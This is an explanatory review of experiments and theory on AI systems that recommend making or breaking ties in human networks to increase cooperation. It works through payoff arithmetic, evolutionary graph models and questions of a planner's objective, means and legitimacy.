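# AI systems that rewire human social networks to increase cooperation, and how to align them

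## What it means for an AI to restructure a social network

For researchers who study cooperation, a social network is a group of people and the links through which they affect one another. People make and break these links all the time. Since about 2020, researchers have tested whether software can change them to make the whole group more cooperative. The program tracks who cooperates and suggests whom people might connect with or drop. Most of the direct evidence comes from online experiments in which strangers play a simple game for real money.

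Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, put sixteen people at a time into such a network and gave each of them a dollar. The game lasted thirty rounds, though the players did not know that. In each round, a player who cooperates pays five cents for each neighbour, and each neighbour receives ten. A player who defects pays nothing and gives nothing. The choice applies to all of a player's neighbours, so she cannot reward some and punish others. Suppose she has five neighbours, whom she knows only by randomly generated names, and her screen shows that one of them defected. A bot, a small program that occupies a place in the network like any other player, then offers her the chance to cut her tie with that neighbour. If she accepts, they each start the next round with one fewer neighbour.

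In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (2023), McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues kept the payoffs and the groups of sixteen but replaced the scattered bots with a single program. The program receives all the ties and everyone's latest choice, then recommends ties to make or break anywhere in the group. Players accept or reject each recommendation, and the next round begins with the updated ties. Economists use the term "social planner" for whoever sets the rules of exchange for other people, as Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues explain in *Deep mechanism design* (2025), and the term is now also used for software that recommends ties.

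### The arithmetic of one round

Both experiments use a network cooperation game, in which each player chooses every round either to pay a cost for each neighbour, who then gains more than that cost, or to pay nothing. A cooperator is a player who paid in the last round, and a defector is one who did not. These terms don't describe a player's character, and the same person can be both within a couple of minutes.

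Write c for the cost per neighbour, b for the benefit that each neighbour receives, k for the number of neighbours, and m for the number of those neighbours who cooperate. A cooperator earns bm − ck in a round and a defector earns bm. With c = 0.05 and b = 0.10, a player who has four neighbours, three of them cooperating, faces this choice:

- Cooperate: 3 × 0.10 − 4 × 0.05 = 0.10
- Defect: 3 × 0.10 = 0.30

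Defecting pays 20 cents more no matter how many of the four neighbours cooperate, because the difference is always ck. But it costs the neighbours 40 cents in total, since each misses out on ten. If everyone defects, everyone earns zero, whereas if everyone cooperates, a player with four neighbours earns 4 × 0.10 − 4 × 0.05 = 0.20 every round. Social scientists call this conflict between what pays the individual and what pays the group a social dilemma.

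The benefit-to-cost ratio, b/c, is 2 here, and its size relative to the number of neighbours matters a good deal in mathematical theory. The experimenters reused the ratio from *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans* (Rand, Arbesman and Christakis, 2011). *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* (Jordan, Rand and colleagues, 2013), which reanalysed the data from that earlier study, describes a game in which a cooperator gave up 50 points per neighbour and each neighbour gained 100.

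Splitting the payoffs by tie makes it easier to see what changing ties can do. Each cell shows what a player earns per round from one tie.

| The player's choice | Neighbour cooperates | Neighbour defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Defect | +0.10 | 0 |

A cooperator loses five cents a round on each tie with a defector, and saves that money by cutting the tie. A defector loses ten cents a round for each cooperating neighbour who leaves. The defector in the example above, who earned 0.30, would earn only 0.10 if two of the three cooperating neighbours left, the same amount the player would have earned by cooperating and keeping all three. Defecting still earns more in any single round, but it stops looking attractive to someone who expects to lose neighbours over it.

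### A network of six people

A tie is a link between two people through which their choices affect each other, and a person's degree (k in the formulas) is the number of their ties. Suppose six people sit in a circle and each has a tie with the person on either side, so everyone has degree 2. Ana, Ben and Cal cooperate and sit alternately with Dee, Eve and Fin, who defect, so every tie joins a cooperator to a defector. Each round, every cooperator pays 0.10 and receives nothing, while every defector receives 0.20 and pays nothing.

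If this is a static network, meaning one whose ties cannot change during the game, Ana can stop losing money only by defecting as well. Real players do roughly this. Rand, Arbesman and Christakis found that cooperation decayed over time when the network stayed fixed.

Rewiring means making or breaking ties while the game continues. Suppose Ana cuts her tie with Dee and forms one with Ben. Ana now breaks even, Ben loses 0.05 a round instead of 0.10, and Dee's income halves to 0.10. If rewiring continues until Ana, Ben and Cal form one triangle and Dee, Eve and Fin another, each cooperator earns 0.10 a round and each defector earns nothing. Assortativity, the tendency of cooperators to have ties with cooperators and defectors with defectors, rises from its lowest possible level in the circle to its highest in the two triangles.

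The group's total income, however, is the same in both arrangements: 30 cents a round. Each cooperator adds b − c, or five cents, to the group's wealth for every tie he or she has, whoever is at the other end, and the three cooperators have six tie-ends between them in the circle and six in the triangles. Sorting people, then, only changes who gets the money. For a planner to make the group richer, either someone has to cooperate who would otherwise have defected, or people who already cooperate have to end up with more ties. (After Ana's first move the total was 35 cents, because Ben briefly had three neighbours.)

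Sorting may not change anyone's behaviour. Dee, stuck in a triangle of defectors, would lose ten cents a round by cooperating there. She has a financial reason to switch only if she expects it to bring her new ties with cooperators. We need the experiments to learn whether real people in her position expect that, or whether they respond to something other than money.

### Playing, paying and rewiring

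Software can try to raise cooperation in three ways: by playing the game itself, by changing what the players earn or know, or by changing who is connected to whom.

The evidence on whether bots can increase cooperation by playing alongside people is mixed. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, point to experiments in which players who always cooperated stabilised cooperation among more self-interested people. But Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, found that a bot's example had a small to negligible effect on 236 human participants. They put one bot in each group of four for ten rounds of a public goods game, in which players put tokens into a common account and the experimenters multiply the total by 1.5 and share it equally. Some bots gave everything, some matched the group's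 previous average and some gave nothing. One possible reason for the weak effect is that the humans saw only the group's total, so they could not tell who had been generous. This cannot fully explain the result, because people in Shirado and Christakis's network did see what each neighbour chose, and bots that merely cooperated, or copied their human neighbour's last move, still failed to stop cooperation from declining. A bot's example seems to have a fairly weak effect on cooperation, at least with bots this simple.

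Changing payoffs has a stronger record. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained a planner to hand out money from a common pool to four people, who each decided how much to return. Whatever they returned grew by 40 per cent, up to a cap on the pool. The planner controlled only the allocations, and players under it took home about 150 per cent more than under the best of the simple rules tested. In *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, Oin, Zou and Wang (2026) studied a similar allocation problem on a network of simulated players without changing any ties. They treat allocating resources as a separate problem from designing individual strategies or changing network connections.

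Information can also affect cooperation, even when the payoffs don't change. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes an experiment in which bots got more cooperation from people than human partners did, but the advantage disappeared once people learned they were dealing with a bot.

An AI that changes the ties between people changes whom each player's choice affects. The price of cooperating stays the same, and each player is still free to choose. This route differs from the others in what the software controls, but the borders between them are not sharp. Shirado and Christakis's bots also played, always cooperating with the one human each had as a neighbour, and cutting any tie changes what two people earn.

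Tie suggestions also differ from payments and good examples in that the software asks only one of the two people who share the tie. When the player in the opening round accepts the offer to drop a defecting neighbour, she saves five cents a round and the neighbour, who was not asked, loses ten, for as long as she keeps cooperating and the neighbour keeps defecting.

### What alignment means for a planner

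In AI research, alignment usually means getting a system to do what the people responsible for it intend. That definition works fairly well for an assistant with one user, but it leaves a lot out when the system acts on a group. Shirado and Christakis (2020) wrote in *Interdisciplinary Case Study* that they wanted AI to support groups of people trying to work together, not only individuals. Members of a group may want different things, which Tacchetti and colleagues call the challenge of group alignment. They note that somebody has to decide whose preferences to collect and how to combine them.

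The philosopher Seth Lazar has proposed a way of dividing the problem. Lazar (2024), in *Lecture I*, argues that those who govern people through algorithms can do so properly, provided that they aim at justified ends, follow legitimate procedures and have the authority to govern. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) gives these standards the short names "what", "how" and "who". For software that recommends ties they become three separate questions:

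1. Is the objective, the quantity that the planner is built or trained to maximise, the right one?
2. Does the system pursue it by acceptable means?
3. Did anyone have the right to set it?

The choice of objective matters even in the six-person example. A planner that maximises the group's total income would be indifferent between the circle and the two triangles, since both yield 30 cents. A planner that maximises the cooperators' income would choose the triangles. So would one that prioritises the worst-off player, because the lowest income rises from −10 cents to zero, although Dee, Eve and Fin would lose income and could reasonably object. All three objectives could be described as "helping the group". Koster and colleagues explicitly defined their objective as the total that players take home. McKee and colleagues set out to maximise cooperation, but trained their planner on a combination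 of the players' capital and the quality of its recommendations, which is close to that aim but not identical.

A planner's means need to be judged separately from its objective, because it could pursue an excellent objective by withholding information from people. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) lists relevant criteria, such as notice, consistency, transparency and some way to contest a decision. McKee and colleagues let players refuse any recommendation. Shirado and Christakis did too, but in most of their sessions they did not tell players that some neighbours were bots or that bots were behind some of the offers. They also ran sessions in which they did disclose this, and the bots that offered to cut ties with defectors still worked.

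The same work uses bail to illustrate the question of who may set the objective. Magistrate Smith may decide the bail conditions and Joe may not, even if Joe would choose better conditions and explain them more carefully. Legitimacy in this sense means having the right to exercise power over others, regardless of whether the results are good. In the experiments, the researchers set the objective and the participants had agreed to take part in a study. That arrangement does not carry over to a workplace or a town, and McKee and colleagues leave open which stakeholders should direct, steer and fund such systems.

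### Recommended ties outside the laboratory

These questions are practical because platforms already recommend social ties at scale, not just to paid volunteers. Han and colleagues write that recommender systems "curate and rewire social networks". Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, counts an ordinary suggestion of someone to "friend" or "follow" as an exercise of power, because it gives a person a new option for contact. Any one suggestion is trivial, but Lazar also points out that a very small influence on each of very many people can add up to a large one, as when someone nudges every voter in an evenly divided electorate by a fraction of a per cent.

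The size of real networks is not an obvious technical barrier either. The planner that McKee and colleagues trained is a graph neural network, a type of model that takes a map of links as its input, and engineers have applied such models to problems with millions of nodes and potentially billions of links. Platforms differ from the experiments in their objective. Lazar describes their recommenders as models of what is most likely to be relevant to a particular user, which is different from what makes a group cooperate.

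Shirado and Christakis thought that bots like theirs might one day help groups that edit online material together, or reduce harassment on social media. They cautioned that laboratory results do not translate directly into the real world, and that interventions that draw people into tight clusters might increase groupthink and echo chambers. Tacchetti and colleagues similarly worry that using opaque algorithms to shape who interacts with whom could produce the kind of polarised opinion already found on social media.

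## Theory: when network structure favours cooperation

In the earlier example, sorting the six people into two triangles changed who got the money, but it gave no reason to think that Dee would start cooperating. To model such changes in behaviour, mathematicians who study cooperation on networks assume a rule for how they happen. The rule is nearly always some form of copying, in which people tend to do what their successful neighbours do. With a copying rule, we can work out whether cooperation will spread on a given network and how changing the ties would affect it.

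### The rule for fixed networks

On a static network where everyone has k neighbours, selection favours cooperation if b/c is greater than k, where b is the benefit to a neighbour and c is the cost of providing it. *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, 2006) derives this for players with the same payoff structure as in the experiments. The fewer neighbours people have, the more easily cooperation spreads. If everyone has five neighbours and helping each one costs five cents, each neighbour would have to gain more than 25 cents, but in the experiments each gains ten.

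The copying rule behind this result is called death-birth updating, because in the biological version an individual dies and its neighbours compete to fill the gap. In the social version, a random person drops her behaviour and copies one of her neighbours, with those who earned more being more likely to be copied. The result also assumes weak selection, meaning that the game has only a small effect on whom people copy, and most of what makes someone worth imitating comes from other parts of life.

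Selection can "favour" cooperation even when cooperation will probably die out. The model starts with one cooperator in a random position among N − 1 defectors. Nobody tries out new behaviour, so eventually everyone will act the same way. If payoffs made no difference, cooperation would take over with probability 1/N. Selection favours cooperation if payoffs raise the probability above that. In a network of 500 people, an increase from 0.2 to 0.25 per cent would be enough.

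Copying makes neighbours alike, so cooperators cluster together, and this clustering gives them their advantage. Suppose Gia is about to copy either Hal, who cooperates, or Ivy, who defects. Each has k − 1 neighbours besides Gia, whose contribution cancels out because she treated both the same. Let q₁ be the chance that any given one of Hal's other neighbours cooperates, and q₂ the same chance for Ivy's.

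- Hal earns b(k − 1)q₁ − ck
- Ivy earns b(k − 1)q₂

Ohtsuki and colleagues showed that under weak selection the clustering quickly settles at a level where (k − 1)(q₁ − q₂) = 1, so Hal has on average one more cooperating neighbour than Ivy. The extra neighbour gives him b and cooperating costs him ck, so he earns more than Ivy if b > ck. With five neighbours and the experimenters' payoffs, he gains ten cents from the extra neighbour but spends 25 on cooperating, so Ivy earns more.

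This argument fails under birth-death updating, where someone is first picked to spread their behaviour, with high earners more likely to be picked, and a random neighbour then adopts it. Hal and Ivy now compete as neighbours. Hal still has one more cooperator among his other neighbours than Ivy has among hers, but Ivy benefits from Hal's cooperation. They therefore benefit from equally many cooperators and only Hal pays the cost of cooperating, so selection never favours cooperation, however large b/c is.

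The threshold also rises to k + 2 if the person who reconsiders may keep her own behaviour instead of copying someone. On a network where everyone has five neighbours, the required ratio is therefore 5, 7 or infinite, depending on a detail of how people learn from each other. It is hard to predict which version a group of people would follow.

### Irregular networks and effective degree

Real people differ a lot in how many ties they have. Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, found an exact threshold for any network, still assuming weak selection and death-birth updating. Their method traces behaviour backwards. Each person copied her behaviour from a neighbour, who copied it from another neighbour, and so on, so every behaviour has a line of ancestors that wanders through the network at random. Once two people's lines have met, they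 share an ancestor and behave alike. Let t₁, t₂ and t₃ be the average time it takes two lines to meet if they start from the two ends of a random walk of one, two or three steps. The threshold is

(b/c)* = t₂ / (t₃ − t₁)

Gia's neighbours compete for her attention and are two steps apart from one another, so a cooperator has to out-earn the people two steps away. The numerator measures how much more often the cooperator pays the cost of cooperating than those people do, and the denominator measures how much more often the cooperator's neighbours cooperate than the neighbours of those people do.

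On some networks, no benefit is large enough to favour cooperation. In a star, one central person is tied to everyone else and the others have no other ties, so t₃ equals t₁ and the threshold is infinite. Joining the centres of two large stars with a single tie lowers the threshold to 5/2. Allen and colleagues call such changes "graph surgery", and they are the closest thing in the static theory to what a social planner does. With four large stars whose centres are all tied to one another, the threshold is 11/6, which is below the benefit-to-cost ratio of 2 used in the experiments. But this model averages each person's payoff over her neighbours, whereas in the experiments payoffs add up, so a cooperating hub surrounded by defectors would lose a great deal of money.

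Random networks are rarely this favourable. Allen and colleagues generated 1.3 million of them, each with 100 to 150 people, and found that 71 per cent had a positive threshold, which was always higher than the average number of neighbours. On the other 29 per cent, selection could not favour cooperation at any ratio.

Strong ties between pairs help cooperation most. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (Allen, Lippner and Nowak, 2019) measures this with the effective degree, which applies to networks in which everyone spends the same total time interacting but may divide that time unevenly. Each person's score is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares of time given to each contact. Someone who divides her time equally among five people scores 5. Someone who gives half her time to one friend and a tenth to each of five others has six contacts but scores only 1/(0.25 + 0.05), or about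 3.3. The effective degree is a weighted harmonic mean of these scores, and in a large network selection favours cooperation if b/c exceeds it. Small values dominate a harmonic mean, so a few people with hundreds of weak ties raise the threshold only slightly. In one 30-person example, the average number of contacts was 5.6 and the effective degree was about 2.5.

The same paper includes a correction for small groups, which matters here because the experiments used groups of sixteen. If everyone has k equally strong ties, the condition becomes (N/k − 2)b > (N − 2)c. For N = 16 the thresholds are much higher than the simple rule suggests:

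| Neighbours per person | b/c needed in a very large network | b/c needed among sixteen people |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 11.7 |
| 8 | 8 | no ratio is enough |

In a small group, the people a cooperator competes with often share her neighbours, so clustering gives her less of an advantage. At a benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) of 2, selection would not favour cooperation on any connected network of sixteen people who all have the same number of neighbours. This is consistent with the decay of cooperation that Rand, Arbesman and Christakis saw on fixed networks, though other explanations also fit. Experimenters have since tested the b/c rule itself on people.

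The rule implies that fewer ties make cooperation easier to establish, but the group's wealth comes from ties between cooperators. When everyone cooperates, someone with two neighbours earns ten cents a round and someone with thirty earns $1.50. A planner that cut ties until cooperation was secure could therefore leave everyone poorer than they would be in a denser network where cooperation was less secure.

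### When players can change their ties

*Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties* (Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts, 2006) tries to explain why people seem to cooperate even in networks where the static rule would often require benefits to be more than ten times costs. Film actors in one dataset had 30 ties on average, and biologists who co-author papers had 15. The paper's explanation is that people can end their ties with others.

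They simulated 1,000 players, half of them cooperators at the start. All players, defectors included, are satisfied with a tie to a cooperator and dissatisfied with a tie to a defector. One of two things happens at each step:

1. A random player compares her total payoff with that of a random neighbour and may copy that neighbour's behaviour. The further ahead the neighbour is, the likelier she is to copy.
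2. A tie comes up for review. If one player is dissatisfied, she may redirect the tie to a random neighbour of her current partner, and her chance of managing this is higher if she earns more than the partner does. If both are dissatisfied, the tie always moves, and the higher earner is likelier to keep her end of it.

The total number of ties never changes. Redirecting a tie from a defector to one of the defector's neighbours makes sense because defectors also seek out cooperators, so those neighbours are fairly likely to be cooperators.

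Santos and colleagues' main result is that cooperation spreads when ties come up for review often enough relative to how often players reconsider their behaviour. They call this ratio W. With b/c = 2 and an average of 30 ties, cooperation died out when W was zero, but cooperators took over the whole population when W was above a critical value of about 4. The static rule would have required b/c above 30. The critical value of W rises with the number of ties, since each player has more bad ties to get rid of. It falls when payoffs matter less to players' decisions, because cooperators then survive longer while they rearrange their ties.

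One could think of a social planner as a way to raise W. Software that repeatedly lets people drop defectors makes it likely that a defector loses income before anyone copies her. But the comparison is loose, because players in the experiments could turn down the planner's recommendations. In the model, nobody can refuse a new tie, so a defector who loses one partner can link to another.

Pacheco, Traulsen and Nowak (2006), in *Co-evolution of strategy and structure in complex networks with dynamical linking*, showed that when ties change much faster than behaviour, rewiring has the same effect as a change in the payoffs. In the game from the experiments, a tie with a cooperator is worth five cents a round to another cooperator and ten to a defector. Suppose people form ties at the same rate whatever they do, but ties between two cooperators last three times as long as ties between a cooperator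 and a defector. Over the life of a tie with a cooperator, another cooperator then collects 15 cents for every ten that a defector collects, so cooperating with cooperators earns more than defecting against them.

Among defectors, defecting is still the better choice, because a lone cooperator only loses money. Game theorists call this a coordination game, in which each person does best by doing what most others do. With the numbers above, cooperation takes over if more than half of the players cooperate at the start, and otherwise it collapses. If the ties between cooperators lasted less than twice as long as the mixed ones, cooperation would lose from any starting point. *Coevolutionary games* (Perc and Szolnoki, 2009) describes the same shift from a prisoner's dilemma to a coordination game, and notes that the results approach those for static networks as rewiring slows.

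Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2010), in *Evolution of Cooperation on Stochastic Dynamical Networks*, reached a similar conclusion using a model with a fixed total number of ties. Ties break at random, and one of the two players then finds a new partner at random. Cooperation does better when ties between cooperators and defectors are more fragile and ties between cooperators are more durable. An AI system that suggests cutting a tie with a defector makes the first kind of tie more fragile. Frequent breaks between two defectors also helped, which is surprising because they might free defectors to exploit other cooperators.

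If this picture is right, a planner should intervene early, while enough people still cooperate to keep the group above the tipping point. But the formulas hold only when ties have time to settle between changes of behaviour, and players in the experiments choose again every round. Analytic work still makes the same assumption. *Mean-field imitation dynamics on fast assortative networks* (2026) builds on the earlier analyses of fast-changing ties. It also cites a model in which pairs stay together only if both cooperate, which leads to a stable mix of cooperators and defectors rather than one type taking over.

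### Ties that change regardless of behaviour

Ties often change for reasons unrelated to who cooperates, as when people move house or a school year ends. Such changes can sometimes help cooperation, even though they may break up clusters of cooperators. *Strategy evolution on dynamic networks* (Su, McAvoy and Plotkin, 2023) models a population divided into two halves joined by one tie. One half forms a star, everyone in the other half has a tie with everyone else, and the halves swap structures from time to time. In the populations the paper examined most closely, selection opposed cooperation at any b/c when the network stayed in one arrangement, but favoured it once b/c passed about 7 when the halves switched.

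So a planner might raise cooperation without tracking who cooperates, which would help protect privacy. But a threshold of 7 is still well above the ratio in the experiments, and the effect depends on particular network shapes.

The timing of interactions also affects cooperation. *Promoting collective cooperation through temporal interactions* (Meng, McAvoy and Li, 2024) derives a condition for selection to favour cooperation when different ties are active at different times, and concludes that hubs should interact late. In one 20-person network, the threshold was just under 20 when the well-connected people interacted first, and markedly lower when the order was reversed. The intuition is that early interactions count for more, and selection favours cooperation more readily when they are between people with few ties. *Temporality modulates the effect of network heterogeneity on cooperation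 fixation* (2026) reports that uneven numbers of ties, which raise the threshold on a static network, can promote cooperation when only a random part of the network is active at a time.

These results all assume weak selection. Wang, Li and Szolnoki (2026), in *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity*, list strong selection and co-evolving ties among the problems theorists are still trying to analyse exactly. When payoffs matter more, a population can stay near a mixture of cooperators and defectors instead of settling on one behaviour, and the probability of a complete takeover then tells us little about how much cooperation to expect. Population size is another limit. The largest population for which they found an exact solution had about 5,000 members, while a laptop can simulate 160,000 players on a grid. Predictions for a large platform would therefore require simulation.

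### Adding agents without moving ties

Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026), in *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, study what happens when programs with fixed behaviour occupy some positions in a network. The ties stay the same, and the agents work by changing what their human neighbours earn.

A cooperator earns an amount α_C from each neighbouring agent, and a defector earns α_D. Fu and colleagues concentrate on two agent designs. An agent that resembles tit-for-tat answers cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection, so α_C = b − c and α_D = 0. With the experimenters' payoffs, a cooperator earns five cents from it and a defector earns nothing. A neutral agent gives nothing, and cooperating with it costs nothing. The humans follow death-birth updating and, in the basic model, copy only other humans.

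Let p be the share of places that agents occupy, scattered at random. When b/c is below k, the minimum share for cooperators to make up more than half of the humans in the long run is

- tit-for-tat-like agents: p* = (kc/b − 1)/(k − 1)
- neutral agents: p* = (k − b/c)/(k − 1)

When b/c = 2 and k = 5, the static rule disfavours cooperation. For cooperation to be favoured, tit-for-tat-like agents must make up (2.5 − 1)/4 = 0.375 of the network, or neutral agents, which do nothing, must make up (5 − 2)/4 = 0.75. In a network of 800, that means 300 tit-for-tat-like agents or 600 neutral ones.

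Inert agents help by taking up places that humans would otherwise occupy, which lowers the number of human neighbours each person has. Rearranging the formula for neutral agents gives b/c > 1 + (k − 1)(1 − p), which is the old rule, b/c > k, with a smaller number in place of k. With k = 5 and p = 0.75, that number is 1 + 4 × 0.25 = 2.

Adding agents increases cooperation only up to a point. In simulations with 800 places, four neighbours each and b/c = 3.5, cooperation peaked when agents held between 40 and 50 per cent of the places, then declined. The influence of payoffs on a person with m human neighbours is proportional to 1 − 1/m. Payoffs therefore have no influence on someone with one human neighbour, who can only copy that neighbour, however badly the neighbour is doing. As agents fill the network, more people end up in this position and the cooperation level drifts back towards one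 half. Agents also keep cooperators from forming clusters.

For the example with b/c = 2 and k = 5, the formulas give a best share of roughly 0.62 for tit-for-tat-like agents. I would not rely heavily on that figure or the 0.75 for neutral agents, because Fu and colleagues found that their approximation diverges from their simulations once agents outnumber people.

In *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, Hintze and Adami (2024) also studied agents that reciprocate people's behaviour, but found no point at which adding more agents does harm. Their players play a public goods game in which the common pot is multiplied by r. In a group of k + 1, contributing normally pays off for the individual only if r is at least k + 1. Hintze and Adami replaced a share ρ of each player's group with agents and let the players' behaviour evolve over thousands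 of generations under three policies.

Agents that always contributed left the threshold where it was. They made the pot bigger for contributors and free riders alike, so nobody had a new reason to contribute. When players could set the agents' behaviour themselves, they evolved to make the agents contribute while they held back their own money. The press release, Michigan State University's *Can AI make society less selfish?*, describes this as making the situation worse, but in the paper the threshold simply does not move. Only agents that copied the player they were grouped with lowered it, to

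r ≥ (k + 1)/(ρk + 1)

In a group of five, the threshold falls from 5 to about 1.7 when agents fill half of the other four places, and to 1 when they fill all four. It falls because one player's contribution now leads to several others.

The two models give different results for large numbers of agents because people learn differently in them. Fu and colleagues let people copy only their human neighbours, so an agent placed between a defector and a cooperator can prevent the defector from copying the cooperator. Hintze and Adami regroup players every generation, so agents cannot cut anyone off. Which model is more realistic probably depends on whether people can see how others are doing beyond their immediate contacts.

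### Do people copy successful neighbours?

Almost everything above depends on people copying successful neighbours, but Fu and colleagues acknowledge that people may change their behaviour in other ways. To copy successful neighbours, a person has to know what they earn and take their earnings as a guide. She might instead work out for herself which behaviour earns the most, treat others as they treated her last time, or cooperate because she thinks it is right.

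The example changes if a person copies nobody and instead maximises her own earnings in the current round. Cooperating costs her c for each human neighbour and earns her b − c from each tit-for-tat-like agent, while defecting earns her nothing from the agents. Her human neighbours' choices don't affect this comparison. She cooperates only if agents make up more than c/b of her neighbours, which is one half when b/c = 2. The threshold was only 0.375 in the copying model because clustering also favoured cooperation. Neutral agents would never lead her to cooperate, since cooperating would still cost her c for every human neighbour and earn her nothing extra.

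Rewiring is less sensitive to this assumption, but without it the mechanism would be different. In the model of Santos and colleagues, players who lose ties earn less and so attract fewer imitators, and nobody looks ahead. A real player can see that she may lose neighbours in the next round if she defects, and cooperate to keep them, even if she has never compared her earnings with anyone's. The number of ties she expects to lose matters more to her than the number that have changed. A credible threat to leave could then sustain cooperation even when hardly any ties break, whereas the copying models would predict that cooperation fails because W is so low.

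Neutral agents could help to separate these explanations. If people copy successful neighbours, placing enough neutral agents in a fixed network should raise cooperation, but if people maximise their own earnings, the agents should have no effect. The test would be imperfect because a player with fewer human neighbours also pays less to cooperate, and that alone might lead people to cooperate if they are willing to do so when it costs little.

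## Experiments in which people choose their own ties

To judge how much software increases cooperation, we need to know how much people cooperate without it. Some experiments have fixed everyone's ties, and others have let people rewire them without advice. If a planner does better than a static network but no better than unadvised rewiring, it may add nothing beyond the chance to leave a bad neighbour. These experiments also provide evidence on whether people copy successful neighbours, as most of the theory assumes.

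### When nobody can change the network

The largest test of a static network took place in Spain. In *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012) put 625 people on a grid with four neighbours each, and 604 on an uneven network with between two and 16 each. Two cooperators earned 7 points each from their tie, a defector earned 10 from a cooperator, and anyone facing a defector earned nothing. On both networks, cooperation soon fell from about 60 per cent to 40, then declined slowly to about 30. The two curves were nearly identical, although many simulations had suggested that uneven networks would be especially good for cooperation.

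The same people then played 59 more rounds in which the software gave them new neighbours each round. Cooperation had declined over the previous 51 rounds and was already low when this phase began, which makes the comparison with fixed ties harder to interpret.

A player's next move depended on how many of her neighbours had cooperated and on what she herself had just done. Players could also see what their neighbours earned, but differences in earnings did not predict what they did next. After cooperating, a player was more likely to cooperate again if many of her neighbours had cooperated. After defecting, she responded much less to her neighbours' cooperation, and may even have exploited it. Researchers call such people moody conditional cooperators. Gracia-Lázaro, Cuesta and colleagues (2012) modelled a population that mixed them with steady cooperators and steady defectors in *Human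 behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity*, and found that network structure neither helped nor hurt cooperation. Cooperators in a cluster may earn more than the players around them, but that doesn't spread cooperation if nobody copies high earners.

Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014) explained such failures differently in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*. Most earlier experiments had used too many neighbours or too small a benefit for b/c to exceed k, as the theory requires. The team placed 109 Yale students on virtual rings, gave each student two neighbours and set b/c at 6. Over 50 rounds, cooperation did not decline significantly on fixed rings, but it fell when the software moved people to new positions every round.

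They then recruited 1,163 people online and tried every combination of 2, 4 and 6 for both b/c and k. Only three of the nine combinations satisfy the rule, and they are the same three with or without the correction for small groups. In those three, cooperation levelled off in the second half of the 15 rounds, while in the other six it kept falling. Cooperators also became clustered enough that defectors no longer earned significantly more than they did. The difference in final-round cooperation remained significant after controlling for b/c, though only narrowly (p = 0.047), so a large benefit alone does not seem to explain the result.

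The Spanish game has no single cost and benefit, but its payoffs convert into an equivalent ratio. Write T for what a defector earns from a cooperator, R for what two cooperators each earn, P for what two defectors each earn and S for what a cooperator earns from a defector. The ratio is then

(T + R − P − S) / (T + P − R − S) = (10 + 7) / (10 − 7) ≈ 5.7

A ratio of 5.7 is higher than the number of neighbours each person had on the Spanish grid (four) and the average number on the uneven network (about three), so cooperation should have lasted on both. Rand and colleagues object that the Spanish team ran each network only once. This objection has some merit because people on one network influence each other, but bad luck in one part of a 625-person grid is unlikely to explain a matching decline on two separate networks.

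Ordinary reciprocity might reconcile the two results. If people cooperate in proportion to the share of their neighbours who do, and everyone has k neighbours, a player makes up 1/k of each neighbour's neighbours. By cooperating, she can expect to win over about one neighbour in total, which costs her ck and gains her b. Cooperating therefore raises her earnings if b/c exceeds k, even though nobody in this model looks at anyone's earnings. If people respond less than proportionally, the benefit has to be larger. The Spanish players responded weakly to their neighbours' cooperation once they had defected, so a b/c of 5.7 may have been too low with four neighbours, whereas 6 was enough with two.

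This dispute makes little practical difference when b/c is only 2, because both accounts then predict that cooperation will fade among people with two or more fixed neighbours.

### Giving people the chance to rewire

Rand, Arbesman and Christakis recruited people online, in groups of about 20, and compared fixed ties, ties that changed at random every round, and voluntary rewiring at two speeds. Cooperation held up only with the faster voluntary rewiring. According to Jordan and colleagues, the software picked 30 per cent of all pairs after each round at the faster speed and 10 per cent at the slower speed, and told one member of each pair what the other had just done. That person could then cut the tie if there was one, or form it if there was not. Each player made nearly three of these decisions a round at the faster speed and about one at the slower speed.

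Wang, Suri and Watts (2012), in *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating*, let players decide for themselves whom to drop and whom to approach. Groups of 24 played 12 rounds, and everyone could see what every other player had done in up to five previous rounds. Depending on the session, players could make one, three or five changes after every round, every third round or every sixth round. When they could make changes at least every third round, cooperation stayed between 80 and 100 per cent until it collapsed near the end. Even one change every three rounds raised cooperation significantly, and additional changes helped less and less.

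Experience may partly explain these unusually high levels. Only 108 people filled the 2,256 places in 94 games, so the average participant played about 21 times. Wang and colleagues randomised the order of the conditions and controlled for experience, but regular players may still have learned that cooperating early on benefits them.

In *Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks*, Shirado, Fu and colleagues (2013) let each person play only once. They placed 1,529 people in 90 networks and tested nine rates of rewiring, from none to a chance to rewire every pair after every round. Cooperation started at about 65 per cent on average and held up best when 70 per cent of pairs could be rewired after each round.

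When offers were rare, people accepted almost any tie, including ties with defectors. When every pair came up every round, cooperators cut many ties with defectors, but the defectors kept reconnecting, and some cooperators then gave up and defected. Cooperators cut ties with defectors faster than defectors could reconnect only when 70 to 90 per cent of pairs came up each round.

The three experiments give different answers about speed, and their rules differ in ways that could explain why.

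| | Rand, Arbesman and Christakis | Wang and colleagues | Shirado and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the possible partner | Software, at random | The player | Software, at random |
| Who must agree to a new tie | One player | Both players | One player |
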